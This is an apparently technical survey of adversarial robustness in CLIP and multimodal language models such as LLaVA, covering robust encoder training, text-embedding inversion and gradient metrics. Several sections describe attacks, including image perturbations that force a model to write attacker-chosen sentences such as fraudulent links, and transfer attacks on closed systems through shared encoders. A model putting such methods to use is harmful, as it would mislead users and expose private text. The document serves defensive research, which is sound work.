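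Readers notice such edits, unlike small pixel changes, so a fair attack has to preserve the meaning of the text rather than its appearance. Replacing whole words often changes the meaning. The LEAF paper cites an earlier study in which 56.5% of such attacks did so. Changing a single character is safer, but it can still turn "bear" into "beer" or "stop" into "shop". During training, LEAF therefore accepts an edit only if it reduces the number of English words in the sentence, which in effect means breaking a word without creating a new one. The check relies on a dictionary and misses some words, so an attack could still change "grass" to "grads".

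### Finding a harmful edit quickly

LEAF's loss is FARE's with a text S in place of the image:

L_TextFARE = max over S′, with d(S, S′) ≤ k, of ‖ψ(S′) − ψ_orig(S)‖₂².

Here d is the Levenshtein distance, ψ is the text encoder being trained and ψ_orig is a frozen copy of the original. As with FARE, the new encoder should still work with the rest of CLIP and with image generators built on it.

PGD can't solve the inner maximisation, since it needs inputs that can change by small amounts. Trying every edit is slow. "A brown horse" has 13 characters and 14 gaps before, between and after them, so an alphabet of 100 characters allows about 2,700 single edits. LEAF tries at most 2ρ of them, with ρ set to 50:

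1. Choose ρ positions at random, each a character or a gap.
2. Put a space in each position in turn, embed the resulting texts, and keep the position that moves the embedding furthest from the target.
3. Draw ρ random characters, try each one in that position, and keep the one that moves the embedding furthest.
4. For a budget of more than one edit, repeat from step 1 with the altered text.

Suppose that replacing the "h" in "a brown horse" with a space has the largest effect of the positions tried. LEAF then tries other characters there, but rejects "a brown worse" because "worse" is an English word. If "a brown 7orse" has a squared distance of 34 from the target and "a brown qorse" has 38, LEAF trains on "a brown qorse". The weight update moves that text's embedding towards the original CLIP's embedding of "a brown horse".

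The number of candidates doesn't depend on the length of the sentence, so a GPU can process a whole batch at once. LEAF took 3.2 seconds to attack 128 sentences. Charmer, a stronger attack by some of the same researchers, took 15 seconds in its fastest version and 118 in a more thorough one. Training a small CLIP model for one pass with any of these three attacks gave about 60% robust accuracy on the same test.

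For the main models, the researchers trained each text encoder on a single GPU, with one edit per caption, for 30 passes through 80,000 web captions.

### Accuracy under attack

The researchers classified text with CLIP by reversing the usual zero-shot method. They represented each category by an image, and CLIP picked the image whose embedding was closest to the text's. The main test was AG-News, a set of news items in four categories. The attacker used Charmer to make one edit, and the rule against new words did not apply. The table gives accuracy in percent and also covers ImageNet, where the text encoder embeds the class names. The robust image encoders come from FARE at 2/255.

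| Model | Robust encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | AG-News, clean | AG-News, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | none | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| | image | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| | text | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| | both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 77.2 | 0.0 | 71.1 | 37.6 |
| | image | 76.8 | 48.4 | 70.7 | 37.5 |
| | text | 77.0 | 0.0 | 71.1 | 50.2 |
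| | both | 76.8 | 46.3 | 72.3 | 53.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | none | 77.8 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 35.8 |
| | image | 73.8 | 41.8 | 66.4 | 32.9 |
| | text | 76.3 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 47.4 |
| | both | 72.0 | 41.3 | 66.7 | 46.3 |

With the original image encoder, LEAF raised accuracy under text attack by 12 to 15 points and lowered accuracy on clean text by at most half a point. Adding LEAF to a robust image encoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by no more than 2.1 points, with or without an image attack. Models that combine FARE and LEAF have lower clean ImageNet accuracy than the original CLIP. LEAF accounts for slightly more than half of that loss with ViT-L/14, less than a third with ViT-g/14 and none with ViT-H/14, and FARE accounts for the rest.

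Text attacks are weaker than image attacks. One edit reduced ordinary CLIP's accuracy on AG-News to 36–45%, while an image attack at 2/255 reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to zero. But LEAF's protection against text attacks is only partial. On three two-category review datasets, it raised ViT-L/14's accuracy after one edit from 7–21% to 23–44%, still below the 50% that guessing would give on clean text.

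With ρ = 1, LEAF makes a random edit instead of searching for a harmful one. This raised ViT-L/14's accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 54.4%, just over half the gain from the full search, which raised it to 63.2%.

The rule against new words was essential for preserving image classification accuracy. Without it, training at ρ = 50 gave slightly better accuracy under text attack (66.3%), but clean ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%. The embeddings of different class names had moved closer together, as one would expect when the encoder is trained to give "beer" the same embedding as "bear". This risk is much smaller in image training, because changing each pixel value by 2/255 almost never turns one object into another.

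Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder before LEAF, although *Robustness in Both Domains* presents LEAF as the first method to do so. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, they trained both encoders together on attacked images and attacked class prompts. Their text attack replaced a word, usually the class name. On ImageNet, accuracy under this attack rose from 13.7% to 41.3%, and accuracy under simultaneous attacks on image and text rose from 1.8% to 30.0%. These results are not zero-shot, because they fine-tuned the model on ImageNet, and replacing a class name can change the correct answer. The LEAF researchers left simultaneous attacks for future work.

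### Pictures from misspelled prompts

Stable Diffusion 1.5 reads prompts with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, and the larger SDXL uses that encoder and a second one. The LEAF researchers replaced these encoders with robust versions without retraining the image generators. They then used Charmer to misspell MS-COCO captions in ways that moved the captions' embeddings as far as possible from the originals, this time applying the rule against new words.

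A separate CLIP model scored how well each generated picture matched the correctly spelled caption. The table gives the average cosine similarity, multiplied by 100.

| Edits | Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary | Stable Diffusion 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, ordinary | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

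LEAF reduced the damage from two edits by about a third in both generators. The CLIP scores for these pictures are more trustworthy than those for CLIPAG's drawings, because only the drawings were optimised to raise the score.

In the published examples, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the ordinary encoder drew a footballer when prompted for a "griezly bear" with "g?rass" in the background, perhaps because "Griez" begins the surname of the French player Antoine Griezmann. It drew a lizard for a misspelled prompt about a woman on skis. With LEAF, the pictures stayed closer to the subject, though some had errors such as the wrong number of objects. These are worst-case misspellings, and the experiment did not measure how much LEAF helps with the typos people usually make.

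### Recovering a text from its embedding

The experiment closest to image inversion starts from the embedding of an unknown text S and searches for a text S′ that

maximises cos(ψ(S′), ψ(S)).

The researchers used PEZ, an optimiser that Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, had developed to find prompts that match an image. CLIP splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own input vector. PEZ starts with the vectors of random tokens and repeats three steps:

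1. Replace each vector with that of the nearest real token.
2. Compute the gradient of the cosine similarity for this real text.
3. Use the gradient to update the vectors as they were before step 1.

Step 3 lets small changes accumulate until a different token is nearest. If PEZ updated the real tokens' vectors instead, step 1 would often undo the change.

The test used 100 MS-COCO captions and 3,000 steps of PEZ. "Words recovered" is the percentage of the caption's words that appear anywhere in the reconstruction. BLEU, scored from 0 to 100, also accounts for word order by comparing short word sequences.

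| Text encoder | Training | Cosine reached | Words recovered | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | ordinary | 0.89 | 34.4 | 8.3 |
| | LEAF | 0.95 | 46.4 | 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | ordinary | 0.86 | 33.5 | 8.9 |
| | LEAF | 0.93 | 49.0 | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | ordinary | 0.94 | 43.7 | 5.6 |
| | LEAF | 0.96 | 54.8 | 12.2 |

LEAF encoders recovered 11 to 16 percentage points more of the words than the ordinary encoders did. For a caption about an ugly hotel bathroom, the ordinary ViT-H/14 gave "ugly bathroom demonstrating poorly gross" and the LEAF version gave "ugly hotel bathroom showcasing concerns resemble", each followed by gibberish. The sample is small, but every model improved. The experiment did not include an encoder trained on random edits, so it doesn't show whether the gain requires adversarial training.

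The low BLEU scores mean that even LEAF's reconstructions rarely had the words in the right order. CLIP may be partly responsible. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained decoders to reconstruct captions from text embeddings. They found that CLIP's embeddings poorly record how objects relate, which property belongs to which object, how many objects there are, and negation. LEAF can't be expected to repair this, because its training target is CLIP's original embedding.

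### How close the parallel with images is

The image and text inversion experiments use nearly the same formula, and robust training helps in both, but ordinary encoders fail differently. With images, the search reached a cosine similarity of 0.99 but returned noise. With text, the search on two of the three ordinary encoders stopped below 0.9, and its output already contained a third of the right words. So robust training seems to help with text mainly by making a good match easier to find, whereas with images it prevents meaningless matches.

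The results for ViT-g/14 are more like those for images. The ordinary and robust encoders reached almost the same cosine similarity, but the robust one recovered 11 percentage points more of the words. Cosine similarities from different encoders are not strictly comparable, since LEAF may have moved all texts closer together.

Text also allows far fewer false matches than images do. A huge number of images share each embedding, but every short caption could in principle have its own. A caption of 12 tokens from CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 contains at most 187 bits of information, while ViT-L/14's embedding has 768 numbers, which take up 24,576 bits in the usual format. PEZ also has to build its answer from real tokens, many of them whole words, and this constraint acts like the image priors that make ordinary CLIP produce pictures.

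Experiments with trained decoders confirm that ordinary text embeddings can preserve almost all of a text's content. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess repeatedly by comparing its embedding with the original. For GTR-base, an ordinary encoder, this recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, while the first guess alone was never exactly right.

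Newer commercial encoders are vulnerable too. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used a shorter version of the same attack on texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalisation. They caution that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health texts easier to recover. An attacker may not need to train a decoder for each encoder, since Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, recovered the main meaning of texts without doing so. None of these encoders is a CLIP model, so the percentages can't be compared with LEAF's, but the results show that text can be recovered from an encoder that hasn't had robust training.

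LEAF describes its encoders as more interpretable. That is reasonable if it means that a simple search recovers more words, but it isn't evidence of perceptual alignment. People can see whether a reconstructed image resembles the original, but they read text for its meaning. Text inversion scores count matching words, so a reconstruction with "photo" in place of "picture" scores lower even though a reader would accept it. A closer parallel to perceptual alignment would be agreement between LEAF's similarity scores and people's judgments of which sentences mean the same thing, which could be tested.

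In an independent test, *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) searched about a million video frames with 190 queries and compared the rankings after altering the queries. The LEAF version of ViT-H/14 was among the most stable of the seven models when the changes were typos or punctuation, but its results still changed considerably when queries were paraphrased or reduced to keywords. LEAF teaches the encoder to tolerate misspelled words, but its training contains no paraphrases, so it doesn't teach the encoder to recognise different ways of saying the same thing.

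## Robust image encoders inside multimodal language models

LEAF protects systems that use CLIP's text encoder, but multimodal language models usually keep only CLIP's image encoder and process text with a large language model. Their answers are therefore vulnerable to attacks on the image encoder. Several groups have replaced this encoder with a robust one and measured how well the resulting system describes pictures and answers questions about them.

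### How LLaVA takes in an image

Most of these experiments use LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It has three parts: CLIP's image encoder, a language model called Vicuna, and a small projection layer that connects them. *Imp* (2024) describes how the later version, LLaVA-1.5, processes an image:

1. The encoder, a ViT-L/14, cuts a 336×336-pixel image into a grid of 24×24 patches and outputs one vector per patch, 576 in all.
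2. The projection layer converts each patch vector to the size of the vectors that Vicuna uses for words.
3. Vicuna receives the converted vectors together with the word vectors of the user's question, and writes an answer one token at a time.

The original projection layer was a single matrix. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced it with a two-layer network, which improved the results.

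*Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes two stages of training. The first stage trains only the projection layer, on captioned images. The second trains both the projection layer and the language model, on instructions and questions about images. The image encoder stays frozen throughout. For LLaVA-1.5, the two stages took about 26 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

### Swapping the encoder without retraining

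Because of this training, the projection layer only works with vectors like those of the original CLIP. FARE, unlike TeCoA, is designed to preserve these vectors, so the rest of LLaVA should be able to use its encoder without retraining.

The argument is incomplete even for FARE, because its loss covers only the class token, while LLaVA uses patch vectors from the encoder's second-last layer. The loss doesn't directly keep those vectors close to their original values. They probably stay close because the fine-tuning is short and starts from the original weights, but only an experiment can show whether they stay close enough for LLaVA.

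Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model has seven billion parameters, and changed nothing else. They tested captioning and visual question answering. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with captions written by people, gives rare phrases more weight, and can exceed 100. They scored question answering by the percentage of answers that matched people's answers.

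The attacker had full access to the system and could compute gradients from the written answer back to the pixels. The attack ran APGD for 100 steps against each of several correct answers, then attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO and Flickr30k and accuracy for VQAv2 and TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Results labeled "Attacked" use a perturbation budget of 4/255.

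| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | Flickr30k, clean | Flickr30k, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 77.5 | 1.0 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, ε = 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 57.1 | 15.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 | 24.1 | 8.8 |
| FARE, ε = 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.1 | 17.5 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
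| TeCoA, ε = 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 48.6 | 19.5 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 |
| FARE, ε = 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 61.6 | 22.8 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

LLaVA kept 95% of its clean COCO score when its image encoder was replaced with FARE trained at 2/255. FARE beat TeCoA on clean images by 5 to 14 points in every comparison where both were trained with the same perturbation budget. The two were closer under attack, and TeCoA scored slightly higher on VQAv2 when both were trained at 4/255.

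The protection is partial, however. The stronger FARE encoder still lost 60% of its COCO score under attack. On clean images, robust training hurt performance most on TextVQA, where accuracy fell by about a quarter. Reading a sign in a photograph depends on fine detail, which robust training seems to remove here, as it did in the landmark searches.

Robust encoders also made LLaVA more likely to hallucinate, or describe objects that are not in the picture. The POPE benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a given object is present, and it is scored with F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. LLaVA scored 84.5 with ordinary CLIP, 80.8 and 76.3 with FARE at 2/255 and 4/255, and 75.9 and 72.2 with TeCoA at the same strengths. The images were not attacked, so the lower scores come from what the encoder lost in training.

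### Where the weakness lies

Schlarmann and colleagues repeated the captioning and question-answering tests with OpenFlamingo-9B, which uses the same CLIP encoder but connects it to a different language model in a different way. The pattern was similar. On COCO, FARE at 4/255 lowered the clean score from 79.7 to 74.1 and raised the attacked score from 1.1 to 22.8.

They then tested LLaVA on images altered to fool OpenFlamingo. With ordinary CLIP in both systems, LLaVA's score on COCO fell to 25.5, although the attack had never used LLaVA's language model or projection layer. With a FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 or more on the same images. Most of the weakness therefore seems to lie in the shared encoder. An attacker could target a closed system by making the images with an open model that has the same encoder.

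A more dangerous attack makes the model write a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as one with a link to a fraudulent website. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 steps per attack. At 4/255, the attack succeeded every time against ordinary CLIP, 2.0% of the time against FARE trained at 2/255, and never against FARE trained at 4/255. Attacks with only 500 steps had been much less successful.

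Larger attack budgets overcame this protection. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues used the same six target sentences and found that attacks at 16/255 succeeded 65% of the time against the stronger FARE encoder and 27% of the time against TeCoA. TeCoA's lower rate has to be read together with the quality of its captions, because the attack would also fail against a model that ignored the image. At 4/255, neither encoder ever produced the target sentence, but the captions written under attack averaged 80.4 CIDEr points with FARE and 65.2 with TeCoA.

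Schlarmann and colleagues also found that robust encoders made it harder to get LLaVA to produce harmful text by altering images, though they call this result preliminary.

### Two variations on FARE

*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) replaces the squared distance in FARE's loss with cosine similarity. It also compares the attacked image's embedding with the new encoder's embedding of the clean image, so it needs no frozen copy of the original CLIP. An encoder could minimise this loss by giving every image the same embedding. To prevent this collapse, each half of the loss treats one embedding as a constant and adjusts only the other.

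Hossain and Imteaj reported a score of 90.3 on attacked COCO images at 4/255, compared with 83.5 for FARE. Their attack was probably weak, since Schlarmann and colleagues had measured 40.9 for a FARE encoder at the same budget.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, kept FARE's loss and added captions. For an attacked image z, their method, DAFT, minimises

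max(0, cos(φ(z), t_wrong) − cos(φ(z), t_own) + 0.2) + 0.5 · ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖₂².

Here t_own is the embedding of the image's own caption, and t_wrong is that of the most similar other caption in the batch. If their cosines are 0.25 and 0.15, the caption part of the loss is 0.10, and it reaches zero only when the first cosine exceeds the second by at least 0.2. When the researchers used the least similar caption for t_wrong instead, the encoder gained almost no robustness, presumably because the right caption's cosine was already much higher.

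DAFT and FARE were trained on the same COCO images, and both encoders were tested in LLaVA. Under adversarial perturbations of up to 2/255, DAFT averaged 41.5 on captioning and 30.1% on question answering, compared with 39.2 and 29.0% for FARE. On clean images, DAFT scored slightly lower than FARE, averaging 80.8 compared with 82.7 on captioning and 47.5% compared with 48.1% on question answering.

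The caption loss alone did much worse than FARE, with 30.1 on captions and 24.2% on questions under attack. So the captions helped only when the training also kept the encoder close to the original CLIP. One would expect this if the projection layer still needs vectors it can use.

### Why staying close to CLIP may limit robustness

Keeping the encoder's embeddings close to the original CLIP's makes the swap possible, but it may also limit how robust the encoder can become. A robust encoder should ignore the faint patterns that affect the original embeddings, and if it does, it can't reproduce those embeddings exactly.

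The conflict arises, for example, if two ordinary versions of a photograph, such as the original and a recompressed copy, differ by at most 8/255 in every pixel value but the original CLIP puts their embeddings 10 units apart. The image halfway between them is within 4/255 of both, so FARE's loss at 4/255 would pull its embedding towards both of CLIP's original embeddings. It must stay at least 5 units from one of them, and the encoder can lower the loss further only if those original embeddings are closer together.

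Training photographs are rarely this similar, so we can't tell from the example how large the effect is in practice. To measure it, one would have to retrain the rest of LLaVA to work with encoders that are free to move away from CLIP's embeddings, then compare the results with FARE.

### A linear test for new encoders

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tried robust image encoders in LLaVA. Training a LLaVA model for each candidate encoder takes a lot of compute, so they first looked for a less compute-intensive way to predict which encoders would work.

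Their test freezes the robust encoder, φ_r, and learns a matrix W that converts its output into CLIP's embedding space. The training minimises the average of

1 − cos(W · φ_r(x), φ_CLIP(x))

over ordinary images. They then use W · φ_r(x) in place of CLIP's image embedding, classify images by comparing it with CLIP's text embeddings, and attack the images at 1/255. A matrix can reweight and combine information but cannot add any. If the classification works, the encoder must already have represented much of what CLIP's texts describe, in a form that a simple projection layer can use.

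The large encoders AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well on many datasets. Their developers had trained them adversarially, first on web-scale image–text pairs, much as in CLIP's original training, and then on ImageNet. Classifiers trained adversarially on ImageNet alone transferred poorly.

The LLaVA experiments agreed with the test's prediction but covered only three of these encoders: the two AdvXL models and an ImageNet classifier, a ViT-B/16, which is also much smaller than the others. The test looks useful for screening out unsuitable encoders, but it has not been shown to rank good ones.

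### LLaVA with web-scale robust encoders

Malik and colleagues next trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on these encoders, using LLaVA's usual two training stages. They also used AdvXLCLIP-L, which had the web-scale adversarial training but not the later training on ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as LLaVA's ordinary CLIP encoder. For comparison, they retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP at LLaVA's image size of 336×336 pixels.

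The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. The attacks had a budget of 8/255 and followed the multi-stage method of Schlarmann and colleagues. The last two rows come from an experiment that also trained LLaVA itself on attacked images.

| Encoder | Robust training of the encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
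|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | fine-tuning on ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | fine-tuning on ImageNet | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | web pairs, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL-G | web pairs, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web pairs | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
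| CLIP, with LLaVA trained on attacks | none | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.6 | 0.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA trained on attacks | web pairs | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L scored about 28 CIDEr points higher than FARE on captioning and 11.7 percentage points higher on question answering. On clean images, it lost 4.2 points on captioning and 2.7 on question answering compared with ordinary CLIP, while FARE lost 12.8 and 6.0. Sim-CLIP scored slightly below FARE on every average, so these results did not reproduce the advantage that Hossain and Imteaj had reported.

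Such comparisons depend heavily on the strength of the attack. When Malik and colleagues ran a single APGD attack at the same budget, FARE's caption score was 39.0 instead of 13.0.

Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's low scores to the requirement to stay compatible with CLIP. The results are consistent with that, but AdvXLCLIP-L was also adversarially trained on far more images. The ViT-B/16 did worse than FARE even though it had no such requirement and LLaVA was trained with it from the start, so removing the requirement is not enough by itself to raise scores. A FARE encoder trained at web scale would show how much of the gap between FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L is due to the requirement and how much to the training data.

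For a similar reason, the results only partly support a second claim, that training on image–text pairs matters more than scale alone. The encoder trained without text also had little training data. Comparing two encoders of the same size gives clearer evidence about what kind of training helps. AdvXL-H differs from AdvXLCLIP-H in having a final stage of training on ImageNet. On clean TextVQA questions, AdvXL-H scored 21.0%, while AdvXLCLIP-H scored 42.3%, about the same as ordinary CLIP. Training for ImageNet's 1,000 object classes apparently destroyed much of the encoder's ability to read text.

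Malik and colleagues also put AdvXLCLIP-L into OpenFlamingo, where it again beat both CLIP and FARE on the average of clean and attacked scores.

### Training the whole model on attacked images

A robust encoder protects the language model indirectly. Malik and colleagues also applied adversarial training to LLaVA itself, during its second training stage, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Three PGD steps alter the image to make the correct answer less likely, and the weight update then makes that answer more likely. The training changes only the projection layer and small matrices added to the language model, leaving the image encoder frozen, although they call the method end-to-end.

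This training failed with the ordinary CLIP encoder. The average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, clean question accuracy fell from 54.6% to 36.6%, and the attack still reduced both to zero. A likely reason is that a small attack changes this encoder's output almost completely. Training the language model to answer correctly from vectors that no longer match the picture then makes it rely less on the picture.

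With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised captioning scores by 1.9 CIDEr points under attack but lowered them by 4.0 on clean images. Question-answering scores rose by 4.3 percentage points under attack and fell by 2.4 on clean images. The question-answering gain under attack was about 5 points on three of the datasets and 1.9 on TextVQA. The captioning gain may be partly due to chance, since the test used 500 images per dataset and the Flickr30k score rose by only 0.8.

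The training also improved LLaVA's score on POPE from 83.4 to 84.8. Ordinary CLIP scored 86.4 on the same test and FARE scored 77.1, so robustness need not cause as many hallucinations as it did in the swap experiments.

*Double Visual Defense* had reached similar conclusions a year earlier with ΔCLIP, an encoder that Wang and colleagues trained adversarially on about a billion web images. They then trained LLaVA-1.5 in the normal way with ΔCLIP as its image encoder. On clean COCO images, LLaVA scored 120.1 with ΔCLIP, 121.7 with OpenAI's CLIP and 106.8 with FARE. Under attack at 8/255, it scored 76.4 with ΔCLIP, 2.6 with OpenAI's CLIP and 30.4 with FARE.

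Wang and colleagues also trained LLaVA on attacked images. Doing this with ordinary CLIP produced "a completely crashed model". With ΔCLIP, training on perturbations of up to 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy under attack from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 74.8% to 69.5% and the clean COCO score from 120.1 to 108.6. Training at 4/255 reduced clean performance less, but gave a smaller gain under strong attack.

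The agreement is useful but not fully independent, because Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie helped create the robust encoders in both studies. Wang and colleagues updated the image encoder during this training, at a twentieth of the normal learning rate. But when Malik and colleagues updated theirs, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, and they concluded that training should leave robust features unchanged. Wang and colleagues report no version with a frozen encoder, so their model might have done better with one.

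ΔCLIP's stronger results required about a week of training on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, far more compute than FARE's brief fine-tuning. But once someone has published a web-scale robust encoder, others need only repeat LLaVA's training to use it. FARE's compatibility with existing models avoids this retraining, which takes roughly a day on eight GPUs for a model of LLaVA's size. That compatibility would matter much more for a larger model, or for a developer who can't retrain the model at all.

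### Random noise as a cheaper defence

Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to each image before it reaches an ordinary LLaVA raised its scores on attacked images from near zero to about the level of the robust models, while its scores on clean images hardly changed. The defence still worked when the attacker expected noise and averaged the attack over many noisy copies of the image, but they caution that it does not hold against an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

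They explain the effect by comparing the vectors that the language model receives for a clean image and for its attacked copy. With ordinary CLIP, the average cosine between these vectors was 0.53, and adding noise to the attacked image raised it to 0.71. Noise also changed the attacked image's vectors much more than the clean image's. With AdvXLCLIP-L in an adversarially trained LLaVA, the cosine was about 0.95 with or without noise, so there was little for the noise to correct.

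### Robust answers and readable gradients

Robust answers don't yet show that an encoder has readable gradients, because the scores in these experiments measure what the language model writes. A model can keep its answers stable for reasons unrelated to human-like perception. It may rely on the wording of the question or give vague descriptions that fit many pictures. High caption scores under attack rule out the simplest case, in which the model ignores the image, but they don't show which image features it uses.

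CLIPAG's gradients come from the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and a sentence. In LLaVA, the gradient starts from the probability of a particular answer and passes back through the language model and the projection layer before it reaches the image encoder. Even if a robust encoder has readable gradients by itself, the gradients of the whole system could be less clear.

The tests cover only open models, mainly LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2023 and versions of OpenFlamingo, so they do not show how a robust encoder would affect today's much larger commercial models.

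Wang and colleagues examined images altered to make LLaVA write "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." With ordinary CLIP, the changes were hard to see. With their adversarially trained LLaVA and a budget of 16/255, parts of the target sentence seemed to appear in the image as writing. The attack only followed the gradient of the answer's probability, so that gradient must have contained some structure that people can recognise. The evidence is a few examples judged by eye. As with CLIPAG and "fiesta", the gradient produced words instead of a picture.

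## Measuring gradient structure in CLIP and multimodal language models

A robust encoder alone can't guarantee readable gradients in LLaVA because, by the chain rule, the encoder supplies only one of the gradient's two factors.

### What the encoder and the language model each contribute

Let φ(x) stand for all the numbers that the image encoder outputs for an image x, and L for the loss on a particular answer. The input gradient is

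∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ · v.

J is the encoder's Jacobian, a table with one row per encoder output and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that pixel value. The vector v holds the rate at which the loss changes with each encoder output. Backpropagation through the language model computes v, then multiplies it by the transpose of J.

Suppose an encoder takes two pixels as input, one on the outline of a dog and one in the grass behind it, and has two outputs. The first output changes by 4 per unit of the outline pixel, the second changes by 1 per unit of the grass pixel, and neither depends on the other pixel. If v is (1, 1), the gradient is (4, 1) and the outline stands out. If v changes to (0.1, 2) and the encoder stays the same, the gradient is (0.4, 2) and the grass stands out.

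Robust training of the encoder changes J by making the outputs less sensitive to pixels. This limits the length of the gradient, which can't exceed the length of v times the largest factor by which Jᵀ can stretch a vector. But the pattern of the gradient still depends on v.

This matters less in CLIP itself, where v depends only on the image and text embeddings. ViT-L/14 embeddings have 768 values, so for a given image, the gradients for all possible texts are combinations of at most 768 patterns in a space with 150,528 dimensions. If those patterns look right, many of their combinations will too. LLaVA-1.5 instead uses 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 589,824 numbers, from an image with 338,688 pixel values. Because the encoder has more outputs than inputs, any gradient pattern may be possible.

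FARE's loss covers only the class token, which the encoder's last layer computes from the patch vectors that LLaVA reads. Training could therefore stabilize the class token partly by making the last layer less sensitive to some changes in those vectors, which would not help LLaVA. LLaVA's better answers under attack show that the earlier layers improved too, but they don't show what the gradients of the patch vectors look like.

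Some indirect evidence suggests that v matters in practice. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) trained the same image encoder together with language models of three sizes. The encoders trained with larger language models produced image representations that agreed more closely with the representations of separate, text-only models. The paper attributes this to more informative signals flowing back from the larger models. Both this training and an input gradient start from v, but training uses it to update the encoder's weights, while an input gradient carries it back to the pixels.

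Adversarial training of the whole system can change v as well. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked images with a frozen encoder, so only v could change. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues also updated the encoder, so their training could change both factors.

### Turning a gradient into an edge map

A different team, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, measured the gradients of whole multimodal language models. Their method, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), scores how well the outlines in a gradient match the outlines in the image. They designed it to rank models by robustness without attacking them, and it needs only a few unlabelled images. It works as follows:

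1. Give the model an image and take its own output as the target. For a classifier or CLIP, this is the most probable class. For LLaVA, it is the answer the model writes to a question about the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on that target with respect to the pixels. For a written answer, the loss is the average of −log(probability) over its tokens.
3. Replace each gradient value with its sign, optionally setting the smallest values to zero. Negative values become black, zeros mid-grey and positive values white. Merge the three colour channels into one grey image.
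4. Convert the original image to grey too, then smooth both pictures in the same way, for example by shrinking and re-enlarging them.
5. At each pixel, measure how sharply the brightness changes between its neighbours, horizontally and vertically. Mark the pixels with the sharpest changes, such as the top 5%. This gives two black-and-white edge maps.
6. Score the overlap between the two maps and average the scores over all the images.

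One of the overlap scores is the Dice coefficient. If A and B are the sets of marked pixels in the two maps, it is

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

Suppose the image's map marks 4 pixels, the gradient's map marks 6, and 3 pixels are marked in both. The score is 2 · 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. It would be 1 if the maps were identical and 0 if they had no marked pixels in common. Two unrelated maps that each mark 5% of the pixels would score about 0.05.

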